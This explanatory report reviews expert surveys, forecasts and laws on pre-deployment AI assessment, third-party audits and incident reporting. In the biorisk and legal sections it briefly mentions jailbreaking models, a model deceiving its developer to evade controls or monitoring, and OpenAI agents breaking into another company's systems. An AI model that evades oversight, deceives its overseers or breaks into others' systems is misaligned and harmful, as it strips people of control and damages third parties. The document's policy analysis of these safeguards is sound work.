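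(21.5 − 12) / 21.5 ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

An expert who imagined compulsory audits could have given the same numbers as one who imagined better defences against hackers, so the numbers don't show the expected effect of audits or of any other single measure. The bottom row of the table, "competitive dynamics", suggests some experts had something broader in mind. It covers companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. This risk has the largest relative reduction in the table, but testing one company's model does little to slow a race. Rules that bind every competitor might do more.

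The experts in the Delphi study did not think affordable measures would be enough. Even with mitigation, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five of them more than a 10% chance. This is compatible with the high ratings in the 2024 survey, because its respondents had to assume good implementation, while the Delphi experts could assume that companies would do a mediocre job.

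The written comments come closest to addressing particular measures. Experts gave the most responsibility for reducing risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They argued that prevention by these central actors works better than scattered reactions further downstream. That argument fits pre-deployment assessment better than incident reporting, although nobody asked the experts to compare the two.

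Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work, and they propose another Delphi study to rate mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. No such study appears to have been published by early December 2026. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a web page that presents the existing results, ranks risks by how much mitigation reduces their expected severity. It does not rank the mitigations themselves, though it is easy to mistake for a study that does.

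The missing study could take its candidates from the database of 2,206 proposed mitigations maintained by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also ran the Delphi. Experts couldn't rate the whole database, because at the 2023 survey's pace of roughly 15 seconds per statement, each of them would need more than nine hours.

Counting the database's entries would show which measures are often recommended, but not which ones work. Frameworks borrow from one another, so ten recommendations of audits may all go back to a single argument. A framework that divides auditing into eight steps may add eight entries instead of one. Writers also have reasons to include measures that are cheap, familiar or hard to object to. Survey researchers take many of their questions from the same literature, so a measure that is common in the database and popular in a survey does not have two independent sources of support.

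### Testing and outside checks in principle

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* addresses the three measures more directly. A threshold is a point beyond which a model needs extra safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a weapon. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part and about 115 answered the questions most relevant here. As in the 2023 survey, respondents rated on a scale from -2 to 2 how much they agreed with statements about what should happen, so the scores do not rank the measures by effectiveness.

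| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Someone should check before deployment | 1.46 |
| Someone should check whenever a new version comes out | 1.30 |
| Accredited third parties should verify the result | 1.28 |
| Companies should tell an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.16 |
| State actors should verify the result | 0.89 |
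| Companies should make it public if a model exceeds any threshold | 0.81 |
| Companies should assess their own systems | 0.79 |
| Third-party auditors should verify the result, whether accredited or not | 0.46 |

The statement in the first row scored highest of all 98. Together with the second, it supports the 2023 finding that experts want companies to test models before release and let others check the results. But support for outside checking depended heavily on who would do it. Without a requirement for accreditation, third-party auditors scored lower than the companies themselves, and this was one of the five statements that divided respondents most.

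Telling people that a model has exceeded a threshold is more like notifying a government before release than reporting an incident, since it can happen when nothing has gone wrong. Company staff supported notifying a government less than others did in 2023, and there is a similar gap here. Private-sector respondents gave a mean score of 0.50 to telling an independent public body, compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

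Respondents were less sure what should follow from a bad result. Their mean score was 0.83 for the statement that a company should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards. It was exactly 0 for the statement that risk estimates are too unreliable to determine automatically whether a company may release a model. Respondents also agreed (1.13) that it is still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which capabilities. Someone who holds that view can still strongly favour testing, but the uncertainty makes tests less useful, because whoever receives a result may not know what to do about it.

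People who work on auditing gave a similar answer about audits two years earlier. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) contacted 189 organisations connected with the field and received 152 responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit of an AI system. The auditors had worked on systems used in areas such as hiring, insurance, credit and social media, and the survey dealt much more with discrimination than with weapons or loss of control.

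Respondents ranked 13 options for regulation. A law requiring audits came first, followed by a duty to tell people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harmful incidents. In one respect, a ranking is better evidence than a Likert scale on which nearly everything scores well, because it forces people to choose. But respondents were ranking priorities for lawmakers, and someone might put a measure first because it is the most neglected, or because other reforms depend on it, without thinking it would prevent the most harm.

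Auditors also gain business from a law that requires audits. But self-interest can't fully explain the support for compulsory audits, because 95% of the 152 respondents wanted them and 96 respondents had never taken part in an audit. Respondents disagreed about the scope: 53% would require audits only for high-stakes systems, and 42% would require them for every AI system.

The auditors' accounts of their own work were much less encouraging. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the client did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before deployment. Audits and incident reports also did little to support each other in practice. Eighteen of the 43 could not get the incident reports they needed, and 35% of auditors either did not know about incident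 reporting or did not make it part of their audits. These respondents wanted the law to create stronger audits than the ones they knew, so their support for compulsory audits is poor evidence that ordinary audits work.

The two surveys seem to conflict on accreditation. Respondents to the thresholds survey trusted accredited auditors much more than auditors in general, whereas accreditation was among the least popular options in the 2022 survey, where 75 people ranked it last. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since someone can prefer accredited auditors and still think other laws are more urgent. The groups also had different auditors in mind. Much of the best-known work on biased algorithms came from journalists, academics and campaigners who had no contract with the company they were investigating, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that accreditation could shut such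 people out. A company has more reason to ask for credentials when an auditor needs its permission to fine-tune an unreleased model.

The studies of advanced AI are also not fully independent, because some of the same people worked on or answered several of them. Jonas Schuett led both the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey, and two of his co-authors on the 2023 survey, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, answered the thresholds survey. Heim also answered the 2024 survey. Stephen Casper answered both the 2024 survey and the thresholds survey, and is a contributing author of the MIT Delphi. At least three other respondents to the thresholds survey are also contributing authors of the Delphi, and many of the Delphi's contributing authors sat on its panel. The full overlap is unknown because most respondents to the thresholds survey chose to stay anonymous. The auditors are a more separate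 community, so their support for audits and incident reporting is more informative, even though they were thinking about different systems.

### Numbers for specific safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises a study in which experts estimated how much specific safeguards would reduce the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%.

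The researchers then asked the experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median estimate rose to 1.25%. With safeguards in place, it fell back to 0.4%. There were two sets of safeguards:

- AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse.
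- Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards therefore removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The reduction was 68% of the total risk (0.85 / 1.25). These figures are based on differences between group medians, so it may be that no individual expert predicted exactly that reduction. They also apply to the whole package and do not show which part of it matters most.

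These safeguards all make it harder for someone to build a weapon, and none is a pre-deployment assessment, an audit or an incident report. The study did not offer experts audits or reports as alternatives, so it can't show that they prefer safeguards like these to measures that provide information. It does show that experts expect a large benefit from some measures outside the top three, at least for one well-defined danger. Its questions are also a better model for future surveys than a Likert scale because they produce estimates of effect.

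The forecasts give indirect support to dangerous capability evaluations. Experts said their estimate of the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. They evidently thought a test result could justify revising an estimate of the danger. Most expected no model to match such a team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If specialists can be wrong by five years about when a capability will arrive, companies have a strong reason to measure it directly.

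A later randomised trial examined how much AI helps people with practical laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares its results with predictions. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. The risk presumably rises less than laboratory success because an attacker has to succeed at other steps too.

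### What foreign policy and security experts expect

Two American surveys from 2026 reached people who would have to deal with AI in government and diplomacy. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, collected between 30 April and 16 June. Most respondents came from CFR's membership and partner institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America, and 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI.

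Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, did not rate the three measures, because it has no question about testing models before release, auditing them or reporting incidents. The closest question is how likely the world is to have a binding treaty by 2035 with a means of verification or enforcement stronger than voluntary reporting. Someone who answers "very unlikely" is predicting that governments won't create such a system, but may still think it would work.

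More than 70% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would make international governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding treaty. In its summary, CFR calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but respondents rated only how much each event would matter if it happened, not how likely it was. Their answers also don't show support for incident reporting, because an accident serious enough to change international politics would probably become known without a reporting system.

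Their view of governments is more relevant to the three measures. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035, so they doubted that many countries would have a competent regulator. This is consistent with the 2024 survey, whose experts thought that audits and assessments would reduce risk under such a regulator.

National security experts have a similar worry. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, of 111 people, including former senior officials and retired military commanders. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one of the survey's main findings is that the US government cannot verify what the leading AI companies claim. Respondents also feared that officials depend so heavily on the industry's expertise that companies could end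 up controlling their own regulation.

These findings affect the argument for outside checks, though they do not rank safety measures. An independent auditor could help a government that can't verify a company's claims, if officials can tell a good audit from a bad one. The same inability to verify claims limits what a regulator can learn from a company's account of an incident. In the institute's interview *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili stresses that the survey closed just before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, so the answers do not reflect it.

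## How much can expert ratings tell us about what works?

The 2023 and 2024 surveys are good evidence that the experts who answered them favour pre-deployment assessments, third-party audits and incident reporting, but weaker evidence that these measures work. The samples were small and hand-picked, and the question wording made agreement easy. Research in other fields also suggests that experts tend to overestimate how much interventions achieve.

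### Who answered

In 2024 Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, of whom 76 (25%) completed the survey. Another 29 started but did not finish, and the researchers excluded their answers. Respondents had to rate 27 measures against four areas of risk, which makes 108 ratings before any written comments, and the survey ran in August, when many people were on holiday. People with strong views on AI safety probably had more reason to persist. The paper's percentages imply these approximate numbers for each sector:

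| Sector | Invited | Completed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Other | 34 | 9 | 26% |

Industry staff made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who answered. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore have missed practical objections. But this shortage alone can't explain the high ratings. If 80% of other experts and 40% of industry staff thought a measure would work, overall agreement would be 77% with the industry share that answered and 73% with the share invited. In the 2023 survey, about half the respondents worked at AI companies, and the same three measures also received high ratings.

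The 227 people who did not complete the survey are a bigger unknown. If 80% of those who answered agreed with a statement, but only 50% of the rest would have, agreement among everyone invited would be

(76 × 80% + 227 × 50%) / 303 ≈ 58%.

The 50% is only an illustration, and many of these people may simply have been busy.

Respondents also rated risks outside their own specialty. Only about 12 of the 76 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and about 13 in risks to democratic processes. The largest group, about 29 people, worked on AI safety. Respondents could answer "I don't know", but most ratings for any one area probably came from people who specialised in something else.

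### Who chose the experts and the measures

Uuk and colleagues found experts partly through papers they considered influential, recommendations from colleagues and their professional networks. Schuett and colleagues say that their list of 92 people was probably biased towards experts they knew. It also leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These experts would be especially useful on incident reporting, because its supporters rely so much on the example of aviation.

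The 2023 paper had seven authors, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2024 paper had six, and three of them, including Uuk, were at the Future of Life Institute, which had published a position paper on the EU's AI Act in 2021. Nothing suggests that either team distorted its results. But people who work on AI governance tend to know others who think it is important, and a team with different contacts might have assembled a more sceptical panel.

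When selecting measures, Uuk and colleagues also looked for a plausible connection to lower risk, previous recommendations from experts and evidence of success in related fields. Measures chosen this way are likely to get high ratings, so widespread agreement is partly a result of the selection.

The 2024 survey asked a new question, but largely about the same ideas and within the same community, so it does not independently confirm the 2023 survey either. The first 50 entries on its initial list of candidate measures repeat the 2023 statements almost word for word. The paper cites the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of its final 27 measures, including the top three. Noemi Dreksler was an author of both papers, and at least three people answered both surveys. One of them, Anthony Barrett, was also the lead author of risk-management guidelines that the 2024 paper cites for ten of its measures.

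### Statements that are hard to disagree with

Some of the 2023 statements were hard to disagree with. One said that companies should place "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, and disagreeing would almost mean favouring inappropriate ones. It had a mean score of 1.80 on the scale from -2 to 2. Specific restrictions had lower mean scores, with 1.33 for releasing a model in stages and 1.25 for keeping its weights private unless the company can show that publishing them is safe enough. Support for audits might also fall if a statement specified how long an audit could delay a release.

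Schuett and colleagues suspected that describing practices in abstract terms had raised agreement. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could take the practices with broad support and work out the details. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to find a starting point for industry standards, but agreement on abstract descriptions is less helpful to someone who wants to know which practices reduce risk.

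Two years later, the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the 2023 paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025) reports that both rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy, although the second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people, and that agreement in the abstract is a poor guide to what happens in practice. The evaluator asks whether respondents would still support audits or red teaming that significantly delayed a product.

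The second evaluator noted that some of the statements came from companies' existing practices, so company staff may have been endorsing what they already did. The scores for the three measures discussed here give little support to this idea, because academics and people from civil society rated the measures about as highly as company staff did. The evaluators also questioned the paper's claim that companies need to improve their risk management. Respondents said what companies should do, which is not evidence of what companies were doing. Pacchiardi, who helped to organise the evaluations, had also answered the 2024 survey.

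### What respondents had to assume

Uuk and colleagues described the measures in more detail, but they told respondents to assume that the measures were legally required and well executed, and that the regulator was competent. This makes it unclear exactly what people were rating. A competent regulator who received an alarming audit would presumably try to stop the release, so a high rating for audits may be a rating for audits combined with a regulator who acts on them. In a pilot survey of 15 people, one expert wrote that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and can block failing models from the market.

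Several respondents complained about how much depended on such "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the measures' practical impact. They also warn against treating agreement as endorsement, because they did not ask respondents to weigh the drawbacks. An expert could believe a measure would work but still oppose it because it would delay useful products or favour large companies that can afford to comply.

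The pilot came closer than the main survey to measuring the size of the benefit, because its respondents rated how effective each measure would be over the next five years, whereas the main survey asked only how far they agreed that it would reduce risk. No measure received the top rating, "extremely effective", from a majority.

### Combined measures

The pilot listed safety incident reports and the sharing of security information as separate measures, and neither was among its five highest-rated. The paper appears to list the pilot's 37 measures in order of rating, since the first five and last five match the highest- and lowest-rated ones. If so, incident reports came ninth and information sharing thirteenth. Uuk and colleagues then merged the two measures into one for the main survey, where it had the strongest agreement overall. Pre-deployment assessments and third-party audits had already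 come third and fourth in the pilot.

Combining the two probably raised the score, because a respondent who believed in only one of them could still agree that the package would reduce risk. Suppose that 65% of experts think incident reports would work, 55% think information sharing would, and the two opinions are independent. The share who believe in at least one is

1 − (0.35 × 0.45) ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

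The same thing may have happened with governance. In the pilot, internal audit teams, chief risk officers, board risk committees, ethics reviews and a rule that two people must approve critical decisions all ranked in the bottom ten. Uuk and colleagues combined these five as "risk-focused governance structures", which had 59% to 79% agreement in the main survey, depending on the area of risk. The pilot was tiny and used a different scale from the survey, so combining the measures may not explain all of the improvement.

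### Is the order of the top measures secure?

Across the four areas of risk, the highest agreement was 91% for incident reporting and information sharing, 87% for third-party audits and 86% for pre-deployment assessments. With 76 respondents, that is about 69, 66 and 65 people, so the gap between first and second place is only about three people.

Even in a random sample of 76 people, a result of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of

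1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 76) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points in either direction. That covers only the luck of the draw. Because the researchers chose the experts and most of them did not answer, the real uncertainty is larger.

When the same people have rated two measures, the right way to compare them is a paired test, not a check for overlapping margins of error. Some people rate every measure generously and others are sceptical of them all. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the people who endorsed one of the two measures but not the other.

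Suppose that 65 people think measure A would work and 55 think measure B would. If everyone who supports B also supports A, then ten people support only A and nobody supports only B. If the measures were really equally popular, each of those ten would be as likely to support only B as only A. The chance that all ten would fall on the same side is

2 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

That is strong evidence that A is more popular. But the same totals could come from 21 people who support only A and 11 who support only B. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so this would be much weaker evidence. A researcher needs each person's answers to tell these cases apart. The paper gives percentages, which are not enough, and reports no paired tests.

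The survey can separate strong measures from weak ones, but it cannot put the strongest in order. The top two measures scored 69 and 66. If both scores came from the same area of risk, the gap would not be convincing evidence of a real difference, however the two groups of supporters overlapped. In the most favourable case, three people would have supported only the leader and nobody only the runner-up, and chance would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. In the least favourable case, the split would be ten to seven, and the figure rises to 63%. Larger gaps are more reliable. A measure with 65 supporters would pass a paired test against one with 45, whatever the overlap.

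Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. A different measure came first here, with almost two thirds choosing third-party audits. Uuk and colleagues report that all three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of these selections, but picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37% of the time. Audits are well above that level, but a measure only slightly above 40% would not have clearly beaten random choice.

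### How well do experts predict what works?

Nobody can check whether the respondents were right, because "strongly agree" is not a numerical prediction. In other fields, researchers have asked experts to predict the results of experiments and then scored the predictions for accuracy.

In an experiment described in *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) varied how they motivated nearly 10,000 online workers to do a simple task, for example with different payments or comparisons with other people. They showed 208 economists and psychologists the results for three versions and asked them to predict the results for the other 15. The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, where 1 would be perfect, and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. This supports asking a group of experts rather than relying on one.

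The study gives less support to choosing experts for their reputations. Senior academics, frequently cited ones and those who had published on the topic were no more accurate than the other experts. Experts predicted the size of the results better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions. The average forecast from a group of online workers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Experts who know a lot about a subject may therefore not be especially good at ranking interventions. However, the workers came from the same online platform as the people in the experiment, so this result does not show that the public could rank AI safety measures.

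Experts also tend to be too optimistic. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

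In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) found that, across five studies, 640 behavioural scientists predicted results no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse.

These findings are compatible because experts can rank interventions correctly while overestimating their effects. Suppose that three interventions have true effects of 1, 3 and 5, and experts predict 2, 6 and 10. The experts get the order right, but their average error is 3, the same as if they had predicted no effect each time. Halving their forecasts would remove the error entirely. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this kind of correction, along with giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Nobody yet knows how large the correction should be for AI safety measures.

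Expertise sometimes improves forecasts. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly social trends. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But teams with topic expertise were more accurate than other teams, as were those that used simpler models and relied on past data. AI experts have little past data of this kind on audits or incident reports.

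The AI forecasts described earlier are a reason not to assume that specialists' judgements about AI are accurate. Most experts expected it to take years longer than it did for a model to match top virologists, and superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial better than specialists did. However, these forecasts were about what AI could do or help people do, and someone who got them wrong could still be right about audits.

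Averaging opinions also helps less when people make the same mistakes. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 76 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine people. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about three. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety experts, but many of them read the same papers and draw on the same comparisons with aviation and finance. If aviation is a misleading model for AI, asking more people who rely on it will not correct the mistake.

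### What ratings are good for

Expert ratings are useful for narrowing a long list of proposals. A government probably should not start by paying to test a measure that most specialists consider ineffective even under ideal conditions. High ratings help identify measures that deserve a proper trial, and the experts' comments can help determine what to examine in it, such as how much access an auditor needs. If a regulator has to act before any trial is complete, the ratings are better than nothing, particularly for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. The ratings are a poor basis for deciding whether to spend the next million pounds on audits or on incident reporting, because that decision depends on how large the benefit is and how much it costs.

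Some of the 2024 respondents wanted specific scenarios, such as a government using AI to develop a new pathogen. A future survey could describe such a scenario, specify an audit's length, cost and level of access, and ask how much the audit would reduce the probability of serious harm. Researchers could also ask experts to predict the results of planned trials, which would show whose judgement to trust.

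Language models could make predictions too. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested them on 3,068 effects from 39 papers. The models made forecasts from the researchers' plans, and the results used to check them came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than always predicting no effect. Models could make similar forecasts for a trial of audits or incident reporting once researchers had designed one.

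## Are the measures required, well carried out and competently supervised?

In their 2024 survey, Uuk and colleagues asked experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised the work. As of early December 2026, the legal assumption is most accurate for incident reporting, which the EU and California require for some serious incidents. It is least accurate for third-party audits. Experts had to imagine that developers must let outsiders audit a model before release, but neither the EU AI Act nor any American state law now in force plainly requires this.

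### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details one way to meet them.

In the United States, the rules come from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and New York's governor signed the current version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The two state columns below are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which share most of their wording.

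| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^25 operations, plus others the Commission designates | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with a link to New York |
| Companies | Any that put such a model on the EU market | All developers of such models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
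| Assessment before release | Compulsory | Large developers must follow their own published framework and summarise the results at release | Same as California |
| Outside evaluation | Code signatories commit to it, with exceptions | Voluntary, but large developers must disclose how far they used it | Same as California |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
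| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. New York's duties do not begin until January 2027, so of these two state laws, only California's applies to developers in late 2026.

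#### Assessment before release

The EU Act directly requires developers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The American laws instead require large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, test models against them and use the results in deciding whether to deploy.

The states don't set a standard for the framework's contents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by doing very little if its framework is weak, but break the law if it falls short of a demanding one.

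Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. As both laws are worded, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. Several companies have already weakened earlier pledges to pause development, and these laws would not have stopped them from doing so openly.

The states require more on internal use than many experts supported in 2023. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

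#### Outside evaluation

California's legislature has twice tried to make audits compulsory. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire third-party auditors to check their compliance. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause to meet opponents' objections. The final version instead requires large developers to explain their approach to using third parties and report how much those parties were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that it used none.

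The EU's Code goes further by committing its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. Meta declined to sign the Code. It still has to comply with the Act, but it can try to show that it does in other ways.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The Act requires large developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not start until January 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

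The Illinois audit also differs from the pre-deployment model audit that experts rated in 2024. The Illinois auditor checks a developer's compliance once a year, possibly months after a release. Such an annual check is closer to the governance audits that received a lower score in 2023.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Experts in the thresholds survey trusted accredited auditors far more than auditors in general, so a registry may make audits more credible. But SB 53 still lets developers decide whether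 to use an outside assessor.

#### Incident reports

Incident reporting is the most clearly compulsory of the three measures, but the American definition of an incident is narrow. California and New York require a report in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
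- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these categories can include a near miss. An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader, but late amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. The law therefore leaves out many of the near misses that experts hoped to learn from.

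Within a year, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in the Hugging Face incident, which SB 53 did not cover, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars in damage can count only under the last category, which concerns deception of the developer, not an attack on someone else. The EU's Code is broader here, because signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt.

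#### Which developers escape

All these laws use training computation to determine which models they cover, and the American threshold is ten times the EU's. The state laws don't cover a dangerous model trained with less computation than their threshold. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, such models may become more common as training grows more efficient.

Outsiders can also struggle to tell whether SB 53 applies to a model, because developers do not have to state in the release report how much computation they used. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it, which should at least show who accepts that the state's law applies to them.

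#### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are still proposals. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress adopted it, federal duties could replace some of developers' current state duties.

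U.S. federal documents on AI so far contain little detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed documents dating from January 2020 to January 2026. The researchers used Claude to record which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out specific measures against them. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it in any depth. The researchers caution that general laws may address some of the same risks, so a lack of detail in these documents does not prove that a risk is unregulated.

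### Do companies carry the measures out well?

The best independent assessments suggest that companies carry out these measures unevenly and seldom very well. No company scored above C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, though a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor work. The difference may not matter much to a regulator or a customer, since neither can rely on good work that they can't see.

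California's SB 53 had been in force for five months when the index closed in June. The four companies that had not published dangerous capability evaluations did not necessarily break the law, since all four are Chinese or French and may fall below its thresholds for computation or revenue. The index measures good practice, which is a higher standard than the law's.

Every company could therefore comply with the law while the survey's second assumption fails. SB 53 punishes a large developer for publishing nothing, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or ignoring its own framework, but not for using a weak test, asking the wrong questions or giving an evaluator too little time. A false statement is also lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes but makes a careless assessment hard to challenge.

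The laws make some kinds of bad practice riskier. Before SB 53, a company faced no specific penalty for announcing a safety policy and quietly disregarding it. Now the policy is enforceable for as long as the company keeps it in place. The duty to publish also gives outsiders something to compare. The Assembly committee noted that companies' release documents varied so much in depth that some models could look safer than others just because of how their developers described them. SB 53 sets a minimum list of contents but allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

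### Can regulators supervise the work?

Survey respondents probably imagined a competent regulator as one that could understand an alarming result and act on it. On paper, the European Commission comes closest. Through its AI Office, it can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. As of early December 2026, it had been able to fine these developers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use that power.

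California divides oversight among several bodies. Developers send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, through an online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other parts of the government. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to change the law's definitions. None of these bodies can block a release because a risk assessment looks bad.

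The penalties are small for companies of this size. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a ceiling of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is

1,000,000 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

The EU's maximum of 3% would come to $600 million for the same company, 600 times as much. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would damage a company's reputation, but a developer that stood to gain much more than a million dollars from an early release would have little financial reason to fear the Californian penalty. California's clause also applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a sufficiently large model has to report incidents too, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

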